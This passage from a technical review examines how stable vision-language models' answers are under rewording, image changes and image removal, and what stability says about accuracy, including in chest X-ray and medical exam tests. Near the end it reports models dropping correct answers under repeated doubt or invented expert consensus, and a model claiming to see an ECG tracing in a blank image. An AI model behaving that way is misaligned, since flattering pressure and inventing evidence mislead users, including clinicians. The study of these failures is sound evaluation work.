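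Simple probability explains part of the link. Suppose a model has the same chance p of answering each version of a yes/no question correctly, independently of the others. If all n answers agree, the chance that they are right is

p^n / (p^n + (1 − p)^n)

With p = 0.7 and five versions, this comes to 98.6 percent. With p = 0.3 it is 1.4 percent, because agreement makes it more likely that the answer is the one the model usually gives. If errors were only random, an answer that stayed the same through dozens of changes would almost never be wrong. Apart from any errors in the benchmark's answer key, most of the 39 stable errors must therefore be systematic mistakes. Testing more variants of the same kind would not reveal them.

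### What stability adds to confidence

A user who can see the model's confidence may not need to test stability. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' data, stability under image changes correlated strongly with confidence (0.76), so the butterfly picture, on which the probability of "yes" jumped up and down, may be unusual. Stability under rewording correlated only weakly with confidence (0.28).

The two kinds of stability were also correlated with each other, at 0.26. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether confidence explains this, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If V is the entropy of the answers across changed images and W is their entropy across changed wordings, then

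I(V; W) = Σ p(v, w) log [p(v, w) / (p(v) p(w))]

The mutual information I(V; W) is zero when V and W are independent. Calculating it among questions with similar confidence and averaging the results gives I(V; W | C). The ratio of I(V; W | C) to I(V; W) was 0.276, so confidence accounts for about 72 percent of the link between V and W, presumably because low-confidence answers flip easily under both kinds of change.

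The remaining 28 percent may be too high. Estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be too large, and splitting the questions into ten confidence groups makes this worse. But Rosenfeld and colleagues report that the ratio hardly depended on the number of groups, which is some reassurance.

Even if the 28 percent figure were reliable, it would only show that the two kinds of stability share something besides confidence. To test whether stability also helps predict if an answer is right once the confidence is known, an evaluator could compare the accuracy of stable and unstable answers that the model gave with equal confidence.

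### Predicting another model's errors

A question that is visually stable for one model is also somewhat more likely to be stable for others. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared which questions were visually stable in each of five open models. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, and the highest was between the two Qwen models. Some questions thus seem to be fragile for many models, but each model is also unstable on many questions where others are stable.

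They used this overlap to predict which NaturalBench questions Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer correctly. The model was right on 82 percent of them. For each question, they recorded which kinds of change had flipped the open models' answers. They trained a linear classifier on these records for three-quarters of the questions and tested it on the rest.

The classifier could pick out 40 percent of Gemini's right answers if 92 percent of the answers it picked had to be right. Selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence picked out only 21 percent under the same requirement. For 1,000 questions, the classifier would accept about 357 answers, 29 of them wrong. Selecting by confidence would accept about 49 wrong answers to get the same number of right ones, because only 87 percent of the accepted answers would be right.

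This result is striking because the forecast doesn't use Gemini's confidence or any altered inputs to Gemini. But the size of the effect is uncertain. If the prediction test used only the 560 images from the earlier Gemini experiment, the classifier accepted about 50 answers in the test set, of which 4 were wrong, and the true error rate could plausibly be between 2 and 19 percent.

The comparison also favors the classifier somewhat, because it was trained on examples of Gemini's right and wrong answers, while the raw confidence scores were not fitted to such examples. A stronger test would also compare the classifier with simpler signals from the open models, such as whether they agree with Gemini's answer. If those signals predicted Gemini's errors equally well, there would be no need to run dozens of altered versions of each question.

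### Answering only some questions

Selective prediction lets a system decline questions it would probably get wrong. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. Accepting only Qwen's fully stable answers, for example, gives a coverage of 43 percent and a risk of 9 percent. Usually, the system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) sets two conditions for this to work: raising the threshold should steadily reduce errors, and confidence should fall when the evidence gets worse, such as when the model sees fewer frames of a video.

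Earlier systems for selective visual question answering, in which a model can skip questions, trained a separate selector on the model's internal activations. In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu (2024) introduced a method for "black-box" VLMs, whose internals the user cannot see. They first showed that a model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answers are correct. BLIP, a small VLM from 2022, answered familiar questions almost perfectly when it skipped the 40 percent it was least confident about. But on OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, and AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to fool such models, about 40 percent of its answers were still wrong after it skipped half the questions.

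In Khan and Fu's method, a small question generator receives the image and the black-box model's answer, and writes up to five questions that should have the same answer. The black-box model then answers these questions, and its consistency is the share of its new answers that match the original. The generator is not given the original question, so if the model answers "red" to a question about a bus, the generator might ask about a red sign instead. Khan and Fu acknowledge that many of the generated questions are not real rephrasings.

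Accuracy nevertheless rose with consistency on all three datasets, though it rose least on AdVQA. On OK-VQA, BLIP could answer 25 percent of all questions at a risk of 20 percent. Among questions where all five new answers matched, it could answer 44 percent at the same risk.

The apparent large improvement comes from comparing percentages of different sets. Only about 40 percent of OK-VQA questions had five matching answers, and 44 percent of those is about 18 percent of the whole dataset. Requiring full consistency in addition to high confidence therefore made BLIP answer fewer questions at the same risk. The same holds at the other risk levels Khan and Fu report for BLIP on OK-VQA.

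Consistency alone did worse than confidence alone. Accepting every fully consistent answer would cover about 40 percent of the questions with a risk of 40 to 43 percent. BLIP could answer 40 percent of the questions with a risk of 30 percent by using confidence alone. The consistency method is therefore mainly useful when the user has no access to confidence scores, the situation Khan and Fu designed it for.

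On AdVQA, limiting BLIP to questions it answered with full consistency brought little or no benefit. At a risk of 40 percent, it could answer 51 percent of all questions and 53 percent of the fully consistent ones. At a risk of 30 percent, it could answer 9 percent of all questions and 4 percent of the fully consistent ones. This fits the arithmetic above, since questions that fool a model are often ones where it favors the wrong answer. *Answer-Level Trust Selection for Physical Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) similarly warns that methods based on agreement can assign high confidence to a wrong number that the model repeats.

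*Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) measures how much a model's answers vary when an image is changed slightly, by a fixed amount, because larger changes would add uncertainty about a noticeably different picture. *SIEVES* (2026) instead scores the visual evidence that a model presents for its answer. It notes that selective prediction is still difficult even though models have nearly reached the maximum accuracy on older benchmarks.

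### Stable answers and stable models

These results compare answers within one model. Between two models, as the *MM-R³* results showed, the more stable one can be the less accurate.

Chou and colleagues found that all nine models were less consistent on their wrong answers than on their answers overall, across all three tasks. On masked objects, for instance, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 had a consistency of 68.0 percent overall and 62.3 percent on its wrong answers. The 13-billion-parameter version was more accurate on this task (34.9 percent against 28.7) but less consistent (64.6 percent against 68.0).

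On open questions, a model's stable answers are more often correct partly because right answers have to resemble each other and wrong ones don't.

A model's accuracy depends on three numbers. If s is the share of stable answers, then

accuracy = s · (accuracy of stable answers) + (1 − s) · (accuracy of unstable answers)

The table gives two invented models that each answer 100 questions.

| Model | Stable answers | Right among stable | Right among unstable | Total right |
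|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 of 90 (67%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 63 |
| B | 60 | 57 of 60 (95%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 81 |

In both models, a stable answer is much more likely to be right than an unstable one. Model A is much more stable than model B, but it gets 18 fewer questions right. Choosing the model with the lower flip rate would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one, though someone already using model B could still use its flips to decide which answers to check.

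### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also raise stability directly. The adapter in *MM-R³* made BLIP-2 more consistent on reworded questions but slightly less accurate. It is a small network that takes in the combined image and question and adds a few extra vectors to the language model's input. Chou and colleagues trained it on about 74,000 examples from the three tasks and kept the rest of the model fixed.

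On masked objects, BLIP-2's accuracy rose from 27.9 to 53.5 percent and its consistency from 82.4 to 88.5 percent. Chou and colleagues attribute much of the gain to training on such images, which the original models had never done, so the results don't show that consistency made the answers better.

A later method avoids this problem because it uses no correct answers. Chou and colleagues, in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, briefly retrain the model on each question as it comes in. The model first answers K variants of the question. One to four training steps then reduce a weighted sum of two losses. The first is

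agreement loss = 2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ [CE(p_i, p_j) + CE(p_j, p_i)], summed over all pairs of variants

Here p_i is the model's average distribution over tokens when it answers variant i. CE is cross-entropy, which is large when one distribution gives low probability to tokens that are likely under the other. The loss is smallest when all the distributions are identical and put all their probability on one token, so minimizing it favors certainty as well as agreement.

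For the second loss, software groups similar answers, takes the most common answer ŷ from the largest group, and trains every variant toward it:

pseudo-label loss = (1/K) · Σ CE(ŷ, p_k)

The table shows results, in percent, for two open models from 2024. The version of the method shown keeps the training step that gives the most agreement.

| Model and task | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
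|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, rewording | 65.8 | 93.6 | 66.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, restyled images | 61.7 | 99.1 | 21.1 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2-VL, masked objects | 34.6 | 99.5 | 29.1 | 30.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, rewording | 49.2 | 85.2 | 42.9 | 44.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, restyled images | 55.3 | 91.9 | 17.6 | 18.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, masked objects | 32.1 | 95.2 | 30.2 | 32.3 |

Consistency rose by 28 to 65 points and accuracy by 1 to 5 points. When Chou and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL on one set of rewordings and tested it on another, its consistency still rose to between 81 and 85 percent.

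In two examples, training made a model's answers consistent, but they were correct in only one. Asked about a road sign, a model first answered "13th street" once and "roundabout" twice. After training, it gave the correct answer, "roundabout", every time. Shown four restyled pictures of a TV studio, it first answered "living room" twice, "office" once and "studio" once. After training, it gave the wrong answer, "living room", all four times.

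This is what majority voting would do, and it may explain why accuracy rose most where the model was already right most of the time. An ablation on LLaVA-NeXT is consistent with this. On reworded questions, the agreement loss alone barely changed consistency (52.3 to 52.9 percent), while training toward the most common answer raised it to 85.6 percent. A majority vote among the original answers would show how much of the accuracy gain requires retraining.

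Forcing agreement can also make stability a worse guide to correctness. On restyled images, Qwen2-VL's answers became 99 percent consistent but only 23 percent accurate, though the accuracy test is strict and probably rejects some reasonable descriptions. When almost every answer is stable, the accuracy of stable answers must be close to the overall accuracy, so a user can no longer find likely errors by checking which answers change.

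### Choosing the answer that survives changes

Instead of changing the model, a system can collect several answers and select the one that best survives changes to the image. Zheng and Kurban (2026), in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, tested whether this beats ordinary voting. Their selector first samples eight answers in which the model reasons step by step. It then makes six altered versions of the image and samples four short answers, without reasoning, for each. A candidate answer c receives the score

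g(c) = (votes among the eight answers) + λ · Σ ρ_m(c)

where ρ_m(c) is the share of the four short answers on altered image m that equal c, and λ = 2 in the main test.

The selector uses 24 short answers in addition to the first eight answers, so comparing it with a vote among only those eight would be unfair. Zheng and Kurban therefore added a control that collects 24 short answers on the unchanged image and takes a vote among all 32 answers. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percent, averaged over three runs.

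| Benchmark | Vote among 8 reasoned answers | Selection with altered images | Control with the original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 54.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| MATH-Vision (visual mathematics) | 25.6 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 49.5 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| ViLP (questions with a tempting wrong answer) | 53.2 | 52.3 | 53.7 |

On TextVQA, selection beats the first vote by almost 32 points, but the control does slightly better, so the gain must come from adding short answers. Long answers may have failed the exact-match scoring more often, since the expected answers in TextVQA are only a word or two long. Altering the images had no significant advantage over the control in any category of question, and it did significantly worse than the control on ViLP. A second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, also scored about the same with the selector as with the control.

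The control isn't perfectly matched, because with λ = 2 the short answers on altered images can contribute at most 12 votes, whereas those in the control contribute 24. Zheng and Kurban also report results for λ = 4, which makes the weights equal. Selection then reaches 89.0 percent on TextVQA, 1.4 points above the control, but is 1.7 points below it on ViLP and 1.0 below on MATH-Vision. The overall conclusion still holds, although altered images might help a little with reading text.

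Zheng and Kurban tested only the choice between answers, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that stable answers are more often right. Their control also relies on agreement, but without altering the image. A similar control would be useful for selective answering. If agreement among repeated samples of the unchanged question identified errors just as well, stability under perturbation would mainly be another way to measure the model's uncertainty.

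## Tests that remove or swap the image

A model can pass a stability test without using the image, for example by always answering "yes". Evaluators can detect this by asking the same questions again without the image, which gives a text-only baseline. If the model's answers don't change, it may not be relying on the image at all.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, combine this control with a paraphrase test on yes/no questions about chest X-rays. They count an answer as consistent if the model gives it for the original question and every paraphrase. They count it as image-reliant if it changes when they remove the X-ray. Together, the two criteria place each answer in one of four categories.

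| | Changes without the X-ray | Stays the same without the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every paraphrase | "Ideal" | "Dangerous" |
| Changes for at least one paraphrase | "Fragile" | "Worst" |

### Stable answers about chest X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested five versions of two medical VLMs, MedGemma-4B and the radiology model LLaVA-Rad. They tested MedGemma-4B as Google released it, with five of its 34 layers fine-tuned to give the same answer to paraphrased questions, and with all layers fine-tuned this way. They tested LLaVA-Rad in its original form and after fine-tuning. One question set had 98 questions about X-rays from Boston, and the correct answer was "yes" for about half. The other had 861 questions about X-rays from Valencia, and the correct answer was "yes" for 81 percent. LLaVA-Rad gave usable results on only 78 of the Boston questions and 732 of the Valencia questions.

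The flip rates in the table are any-flip rates. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of consistent answers that stayed the same without the X-ray. All figures are percentages.

| Model | X-rays | Flip rate | "Dangerous" | Consistent answers unchanged without the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | Boston | 43 | 26 | 45 |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | Boston | 20 | 58 | 73 |
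| MedGemma, all layers tuned | Boston | 4 | 79 | 82 |
| LLaVA-Rad | Boston | 31 | 65 | 94 |
| LLaVA-Rad, tuned | Boston | 22 | 56 | 72 |
| MedGemma | Valencia | 82 | 9 | 49 |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | Valencia | 44 | 54 | 95 |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | Valencia | 24 | 61 | 80 |
| LLaVA-Rad | Valencia | 1.5 | 98.5 | 100 |
| LLaVA-Rad, tuned | Valencia | 25 | 45 | 60 |

The original LLaVA-Rad had the lowest flip rate of any model on the Valencia X-rays, but none of its consistent answers changed when the X-ray was removed. Its accuracy was 82.6 percent, barely better than answering "yes" to every question. Across all the models, "Dangerous" answers tended to have high confidence. Someone who checked only accuracy, flip rate and confidence could easily have chosen this model.

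### How much of the correlation is arithmetic

Across the ten rows, the flip rate and the "Dangerous" share have a correlation of −0.89. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that making a model more consistent tends to make it rely less on the image. But an answer that flips can't be "Dangerous", so the "Dangerous" share can never exceed one minus the flip rate. More exactly,

"Dangerous" share = (1 − flip rate) × (share of consistent answers that stay the same without the image)

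Suppose three models flip on 10, 40 and 80 percent of questions, and half of each model's consistent answers stay the same without the image. Their "Dangerous" shares are then 45, 30 and 10 percent of all questions. The correlation between flip rate and "Dangerous" share is −1, even though the three models' consistent answers depend on the image equally often.

The last column of the table avoids this problem, and its correlation with the flip rate is only about −0.57. Without two rows, the original MedGemma and the original LLaVA-Rad on the Valencia X-rays, the correlation is about −0.1. Another measure is the share of all answers, consistent or not, that stays the same without the X-ray. The flip rate does not limit this share, yet their correlation is still −0.83, or about −0.5 without the same two rows. There may be a real link, but ten results from two model families are too few to establish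 it.

There are also reasons to doubt both extreme rows. Sadanandan and Behzadan call the Valencia questions a "flip bank". In their other papers, they use nearly the same name for questions they selected because MedGemma had flipped on them. If they selected the Valencia questions in the same way, MedGemma's flip rate of 82 percent results largely from that selection. They left LLaVA-Rad's Valencia results out of the main table of *PSF-Med* because of the model's "degenerate yes-bias". Another table in that paper lists LLaVA-Rad's flip rate on Valencia X-rays as 58 percent, not 1.5 percent.

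The paraphrases may also have favored models that always say "yes". Each Boston question had five paraphrases, some with negation. Five is nearly twice as many as the filter in *PSF-Med* left on average, so the Boston paraphrases were probably unfiltered. If a negation reversed a question's meaning, a model that understood it would count as flipping, while a model that said "yes" to both versions would count as consistent.

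Comparing versions of the same model is more informative. On the Boston X-rays, the share of MedGemma's consistent answers that stayed the same without the image rose from 45 to 73 to 82 percent as more layers were tuned. The first increase is probably too large to be chance (25 of 56 answers against 57 of 78), but the second could be chance. For LLaVA-Rad, the share fell from 94 to 72 percent, which is also hard to explain by chance. Fine-tuning for consistency can therefore make a model's consistent answers more or less dependent on the image.

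### What an unchanged answer means

A model may have used the image even if its answer stays the same when the image is removed. Suppose a radiologist always reads X-rays correctly and guesses "yes" when there isn't one. On a balanced set of questions, half the correct answers are "yes", so half of the radiologist's answers would stay the same without the X-ray and count as "Dangerous". On the Valencia questions, the share would be 81 percent.

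Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend flagging any model with more than 50 percent of its answers in this category. That rule would flag the perfect radiologist on the Valencia set. The original MedGemma's answers to the Boston questions stayed the same 55 percent of the time, counting inconsistent ones. Perfect reading would produce a similar rate. The fully tuned version's 81 percent is harder to explain this way.

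The category names are also misleading in the other direction. On the Valencia X-rays, only 6 percent of MedGemma's "Ideal" answers were right, compared with 96 percent of its "Dangerous" ones. We can work out how the model did without the X-rays because a yes/no answer that changes when the image is removed must be right in one condition and wrong in the other. Of the 492 answers that changed, about 6 were right with the X-ray and 486 without it. Including the answers that didn't change, MedGemma was right on 42 percent of the questions with the X-ray and 98 percent without it.

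Answering "yes" to every question would have scored only 81 percent. Either most of the "no" answers can also be guessed from the wording, or there is a problem with the labels or the analysis. Either way, these questions are a poor test of whether a stable model reads X-rays.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also checked their results with substitute images. When they used a black image instead of omitting the image, 97 to 100 percent of the "Dangerous" answers stayed the same. When they used another patient's X-ray, 78 to 97 percent did, compared with 26 to 77 percent of the "Ideal" answers. So the categories partly separate answers that depend on the particular X-ray from answers that don't. But removing the X-ray noticeably changed LLaVA-Rad's probabilities on nearly all the Valencia questions, so the X-ray did affect the model, just not enough to change "yes" to "no". *Mirage Probes* (2026)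 points out that it is impossible to tell from an output alone whether a model ignored an image it had, and that comparing answers with and without the image gives only a proxy.

### Training for agreement

Training rewarded the tuned models for giving the same probabilities of "yes" and "no" to a question and its paraphrase. The simplest way to do that is to stop distinguishing between questions. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found that when they trained MedGemma on agreement alone, it said "yes" to every question and its accuracy fell to chance.

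They fixed this by adding a second term to the loss:

loss = (disagreement between the two wordings) + λ · (loss for wrong answers)

After training on 500 pairs of questions with λ = 1, flips on 158 test questions fell from 23 to 7, while correct answers fell only from 133 to 130. The correct answer was "yes" for half the questions, so always answering "yes" would have got 79 right. On 250 balanced questions about Valencia X-rays, which weren't part of the training, the flip rate fell from 13.6 to 7.8 percent and accuracy rose from 66.4 to 69.4 percent. Training for consistency therefore doesn't have to produce a model that always gives the same answer, provided the training also uses correct answers. A text-only baseline would still be useful, because the model might have learned cues in the wording.

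In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan instead suggest rewarding consistency only when a model's answer differs from its text-only answer. This would penalize even a model that reads every X-ray correctly whenever the text-only answer happened to be right. Training on pairs of X-rays with different correct answers to the same question seems safer, because a model can't get both right without using the image.

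### Blank and swapped X-rays in PSF-Med

*PSF-Med* also measures flips on blank images. If the X-ray keeps a model's answers stable, removing it should produce more flips. The table gives results, in percent, for questions about whether a finding is present in a Boston X-ray.

| Model | Flip rate with X-ray | Flip rate with blank image | Same answer with blank image | Answer changes with another patient's X-ray |
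|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2 | 44.3 | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4 | 15.2 | 85.0 | 19.6 |
| CheXagent | 28.1 | 29.3 | 71.2 | 26.4 |

MedGemma-4B flipped its answers more than twice as often without the X-ray, so the image seems to have made them more stable. CheXagent, another radiology model, flipped its answers about as often with the X-ray as without it. MedGemma-27B was fairly stable even with a blank image, which suggests that part of its stability comes from the text.

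*PSF-Med* describes a trade-off in which models that flip less rely less on the image. The two MedGemma models fit this pattern, but CheXagent doesn't. It flipped the most, yet relied on the image less than MedGemma-4B by both measures. The MedGemma result also depends on the table. Here the 27B model flipped half as often as the 4B model, but in the paper's main table it flipped more often on the same hospital's X-rays, at 10.6 percent against 6.7. If those figures are right, the larger model was both less stable and less reliant on the image, which contradicts the trade-off.

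The two tests must have used different questions or paraphrases, because the way of counting flips can't explain the conflict. Even if the main table gives per-variant rates, the any-flip rate in the grounding test should be at least as high, but for MedGemma-27B it is lower (9.4 against 10.6). The main table uses filtered paraphrases, while the grounding test covers 2,499 questions about whether a finding is present, more than the 956 such questions in the filtered Boston set. Finding out which model is more stable would require rerunning both on one set.

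The results for swapped X-rays also need a baseline, because two patients often have the same correct answer. If a share p of patients have a finding, two patients chosen at random differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32 percent when p is 0.2 and 18 percent when p is 0.1. A perfect model would change its answer at that rate, so change rates of 30.8 and 19.6 percent could each be good or bad, depending on how common the findings are.

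*PSF-Med* also measured attention, the weight a model gives to different parts of its input, on 200 X-rays where radiologists had marked the diseased area. Attention to that area was 8.4 percent when the answer flipped and 14.2 percent when it didn't. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but this result also counts against the trade-off, because stable answers went with more attention to the diseased area.

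### How much accuracy survives without the image

Comparing accuracy with and without the image avoids mistaking a lucky guess for evidence that the model ignored the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for models from 2024 and 2025 on two sets of diagnostic questions, named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. It also identifies 175 NEJM questions that doctors judged unanswerable without the image. The table shows accuracy in percent.

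| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

GPT-4o lost 30 points on NEJM but 1 on JAMA, so how much a model relies on the image depends on how much the text already reveals about the answer. On the 175 questions, guessing would get 20 percent right, but three of the models got over 37 percent.

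The answer options seem to have provided the clues. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20 percent, exactly chance. With the image, its accuracy rose to 91 percent, because the wrong options were now unrelated to the picture. The original wrong options must have helped the model guess, perhaps because the question writers chose them to resemble the right one, or because the model had seen the questions in training.

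Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Mirage*, that four models from 2025 kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks when the images were missing. They trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every VLM they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent.

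Figures like "70 to 80 percent" overstate the problem, because they give the model credit for guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this:

accuracy kept = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

GPT-5.1 answered 76 percent of MMMU-Pro questions correctly with the image and 48 percent without it, so it seems to have kept 63 percent of its accuracy. But guessing among four options would score 25 percent, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share kept to 45 percent. For a small open model, the same correction lowered the share from 83 to 27 percent on one benchmark and from 85 to 66 percent on another.

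Newer models still answer some questions correctly without the image, but how many depends heavily on the test. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions, and average accuracy fell from 35.5 to 21.0 percent without the images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the gain from having the image ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points across ten subject areas. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, 522 open questions about images and videos that people can answer at a glance. It got 53.6 percent right with the images or videos and 6.6 percent without them. Without them, it answered only four questions correctly on all three attempts. The questions had no answer options that could serve as clues, which probably explains much of the difference from the medical tests.

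A stability test would be much more meaningful on questions like these than on JAMA. If a model can answer almost none of them without the image, nearly all of its stable correct answers must depend on the image.

### Different ways of removing the image

How much a model appears to rely on images can also depend on whether the test replaces the image or removes it. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a version of it trained further on medical images, using 400 medical questions. When a gray square replaced the image, accuracy fell by 13.0 points for the original model and 12.5 for the medical version. With no image at all, it fell by 22.0 points for the original and 4.0 for the medical version.

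Refusals are one reason for such differences. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) gave four models 60 image questions from the Italian state medical exam. When blank pictures replaced the images, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2 to 55.3 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 lost between 2.4 and 8.5 points. GPT-4o's drop came mostly from refusing to answer, as did its 3.4 percent on the 175 NEJM questions. Refusing is a sensible response to a missing image, but it doesn't show how much the model uses the image when it is there.

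The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. In a test of GPT-5.1, Asadi and colleagues either left out the image without comment or told the model that it was missing and asked for a guess. Accuracy was lower in most subjects when the model was told. On 200 questions with no image and no warning, all the models the researchers tested confidently described an image more than 60 percent of the time on average.

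Replacing a question's picture with a wrong one avoids the refusals that removing it can cause, and can show more directly that a model uses images. *EngIntervene* (2026) gave five models engineering questions with pictures from other questions of the same type. The models scored 3.7 to 20 points lower than they did with no picture. A model that ignored pictures would have scored the same in both cases, so these models were using the wrong pictures to answer.

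A swap tests image reliance well only if it changes the correct answer. Zafar and colleagues replaced medical images with look-alikes and found that accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points, compared with 48 to 61 points for general images. They chose look-alikes with a different correct answer, but that answer seems to be for the look-alike's own question, not the one the model was asked. In the pairs they made for training, similarity went as high as 1.00, so some look-alikes may have been the same image as the original. The small drop on medical questions may therefore reflect the choice of swaps more than how much the models rely on images.

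Gu and colleagues chose their swaps more carefully, finding a new image for each of 40 NEJM questions that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5 got 83.3 percent right with the original images and 51.7 percent with the new ones. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that models rely on learned associations rather than reading the image. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers. If the answers were scored against the new correct option, as the paper's description suggests, at most 16.7 percent of those could have been right. In that case, GPT-5 must have used the new images to change at least 35 percent of its answers to the correct option, even though it often failed to follow them.

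### Whether answers without evidence are less stable

If answers given without an image changed more easily, a user could detect them by testing their stability. The option-shuffling test by Gu and colleagues weakly supports the idea that they do. When the options of the 175 questions were reordered, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7 to 32.0 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also did worse. With images, all three models scored 2 to 5 points higher after the reordering. But GPT-5's drop amounts to only ten questions, and reordering the options adds no evidence that could explain the gains with images, so much of this could be noise.

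In October 2026, Felizzi and colleagues gave a frontier model the 60 Italian exam questions, with either the real image or a blank one, and then challenged its answers for ten turns. One kind of challenge only expressed doubt, asking the model whether it was sure and telling it to reconsider. The other claimed that three specialists had reviewed the case and agreed on a particular wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed after the first challenge.

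| Challenge | Real image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Simple doubt | 62.5 | 51.8 |
| Three invented specialists | 94.4 | 98.1 |

Answers changed no more often with the blank image than with the real one. Under simple doubt, they changed slightly more often with the real image, but the difference could be chance because it rests on eight questions whose answers changed only with the real image and two whose answers changed only with the blank one. With the invented specialists, so many answers changed in both conditions that a difference would be hard to detect. A second frontier model changed far fewer answers, but its rates were also similar with the real image (34 percent) and the blank one (37 percent).

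Over ten turns, the model changed its answer an average of 7.4 times when challenged with simple doubt and 1.9 times when challenged by the specialists. After the specialists' challenge, it usually changed its answer once and then kept the new one. In one case with a blank picture, the model first answered correctly that there was no heart tracing to read. After one expression of doubt it wrote, "Looking more attentively, I can now distinguish an ECG tracing in the image." Two turns later it wrote that the picture seemed to be empty, but gave another answer anyway.

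After the specialists' first intervention, 110 answers changed, all to the option the specialists had recommended. The model was about as unstable as it could be, but anyone who knew the recommendations could have predicted its new answers.

On 38 questions that the model had previously answered correctly every time, with and without the image, about two-thirds of some 150 correct answers had become wrong by the tenth turn. Of the 100 answers that changed, 99 changed for the worse, but this was almost inevitable because nearly every answer was correct to begin with. Asking "are you sure?" is therefore a risky way to check this model's answers.

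The main limit of the experiment is that the real image often made no difference. In those 38 cases the text was enough, so an answer given with the real image may have had no more visual evidence behind it than one given with the blank picture. The model answered only four questions correctly with the image but not without it, and it abandoned all four answers at the first challenge of either kind. That is a bad sign, but four questions are too few to show whether answers that depend on an image are more stable.

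Felizzi and colleagues also used a single exam in one language, and the model detected that the same challenge was being repeated, which may explain some of the later changes. The noise floor of 5 to 8 percent is small compared with these flip rates but similar to the differences between real and blank images. Unlike a paraphrase, a challenge in conversation adds social pressure to change the answer, so the result may not apply to ordinary rewording.

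Under simple doubt, the model averaged about ten answer changes in ten turns on the four questions that needed the image, compared with six or seven on the 38 that didn't. But it changed its answers to those four questions about as often when the real image was there. For this model, instability seems to have indicated a hard question rather than a missing image.

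## What changes inside the model

A model can give the same answer to two versions of a question but with much lower confidence the second time. A flip test counts this as perfect stability. Evaluators who can see a model's probabilities or activations look for such changes directly, hoping to predict future failures.

### The margin behind an answer

The answer margin measures how far the top answer leads the runner-up. Wani and colleagues compute it as

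margin = log p(top answer) − log p(runner-up)

For yes/no questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan define the margin as log p(yes) − log p(no), so the answer is "yes" when the margin is positive and flips when the sign changes. A rewording that lowers the margin from 5 to 1 reduces the probability of "yes" from 99 to 73 percent without changing the answer, while a much smaller drop, from 0.2 to −0.2, flips it.

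Rewording a question can change the margin a lot. When Sadanandan and Behzadan reworded 158 chest X-ray questions, MedGemma-4B's margin moved by 1.63 on average. In one case, which they picked because the answer flipped, the margin fell from a very large 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" to −0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?", and the probability of "yes" fell from 99.98 to 35 percent.

Wani and colleagues report that adding noise to an image steadily shrinks the margin, starting well before the answer changes. However, they plot this for only a few images.

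On a yes/no question, the size of the margin is the model's confidence on another scale, so anyone who can see the output probabilities can tell when the margin shrinks without examining the model's internals.

### How far the activations move

Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. They can change a lot even when the answer doesn't. To measure this representation drift, Wani and colleagues compare the last layer's activations for the original image (a) and the changed one (b):

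cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

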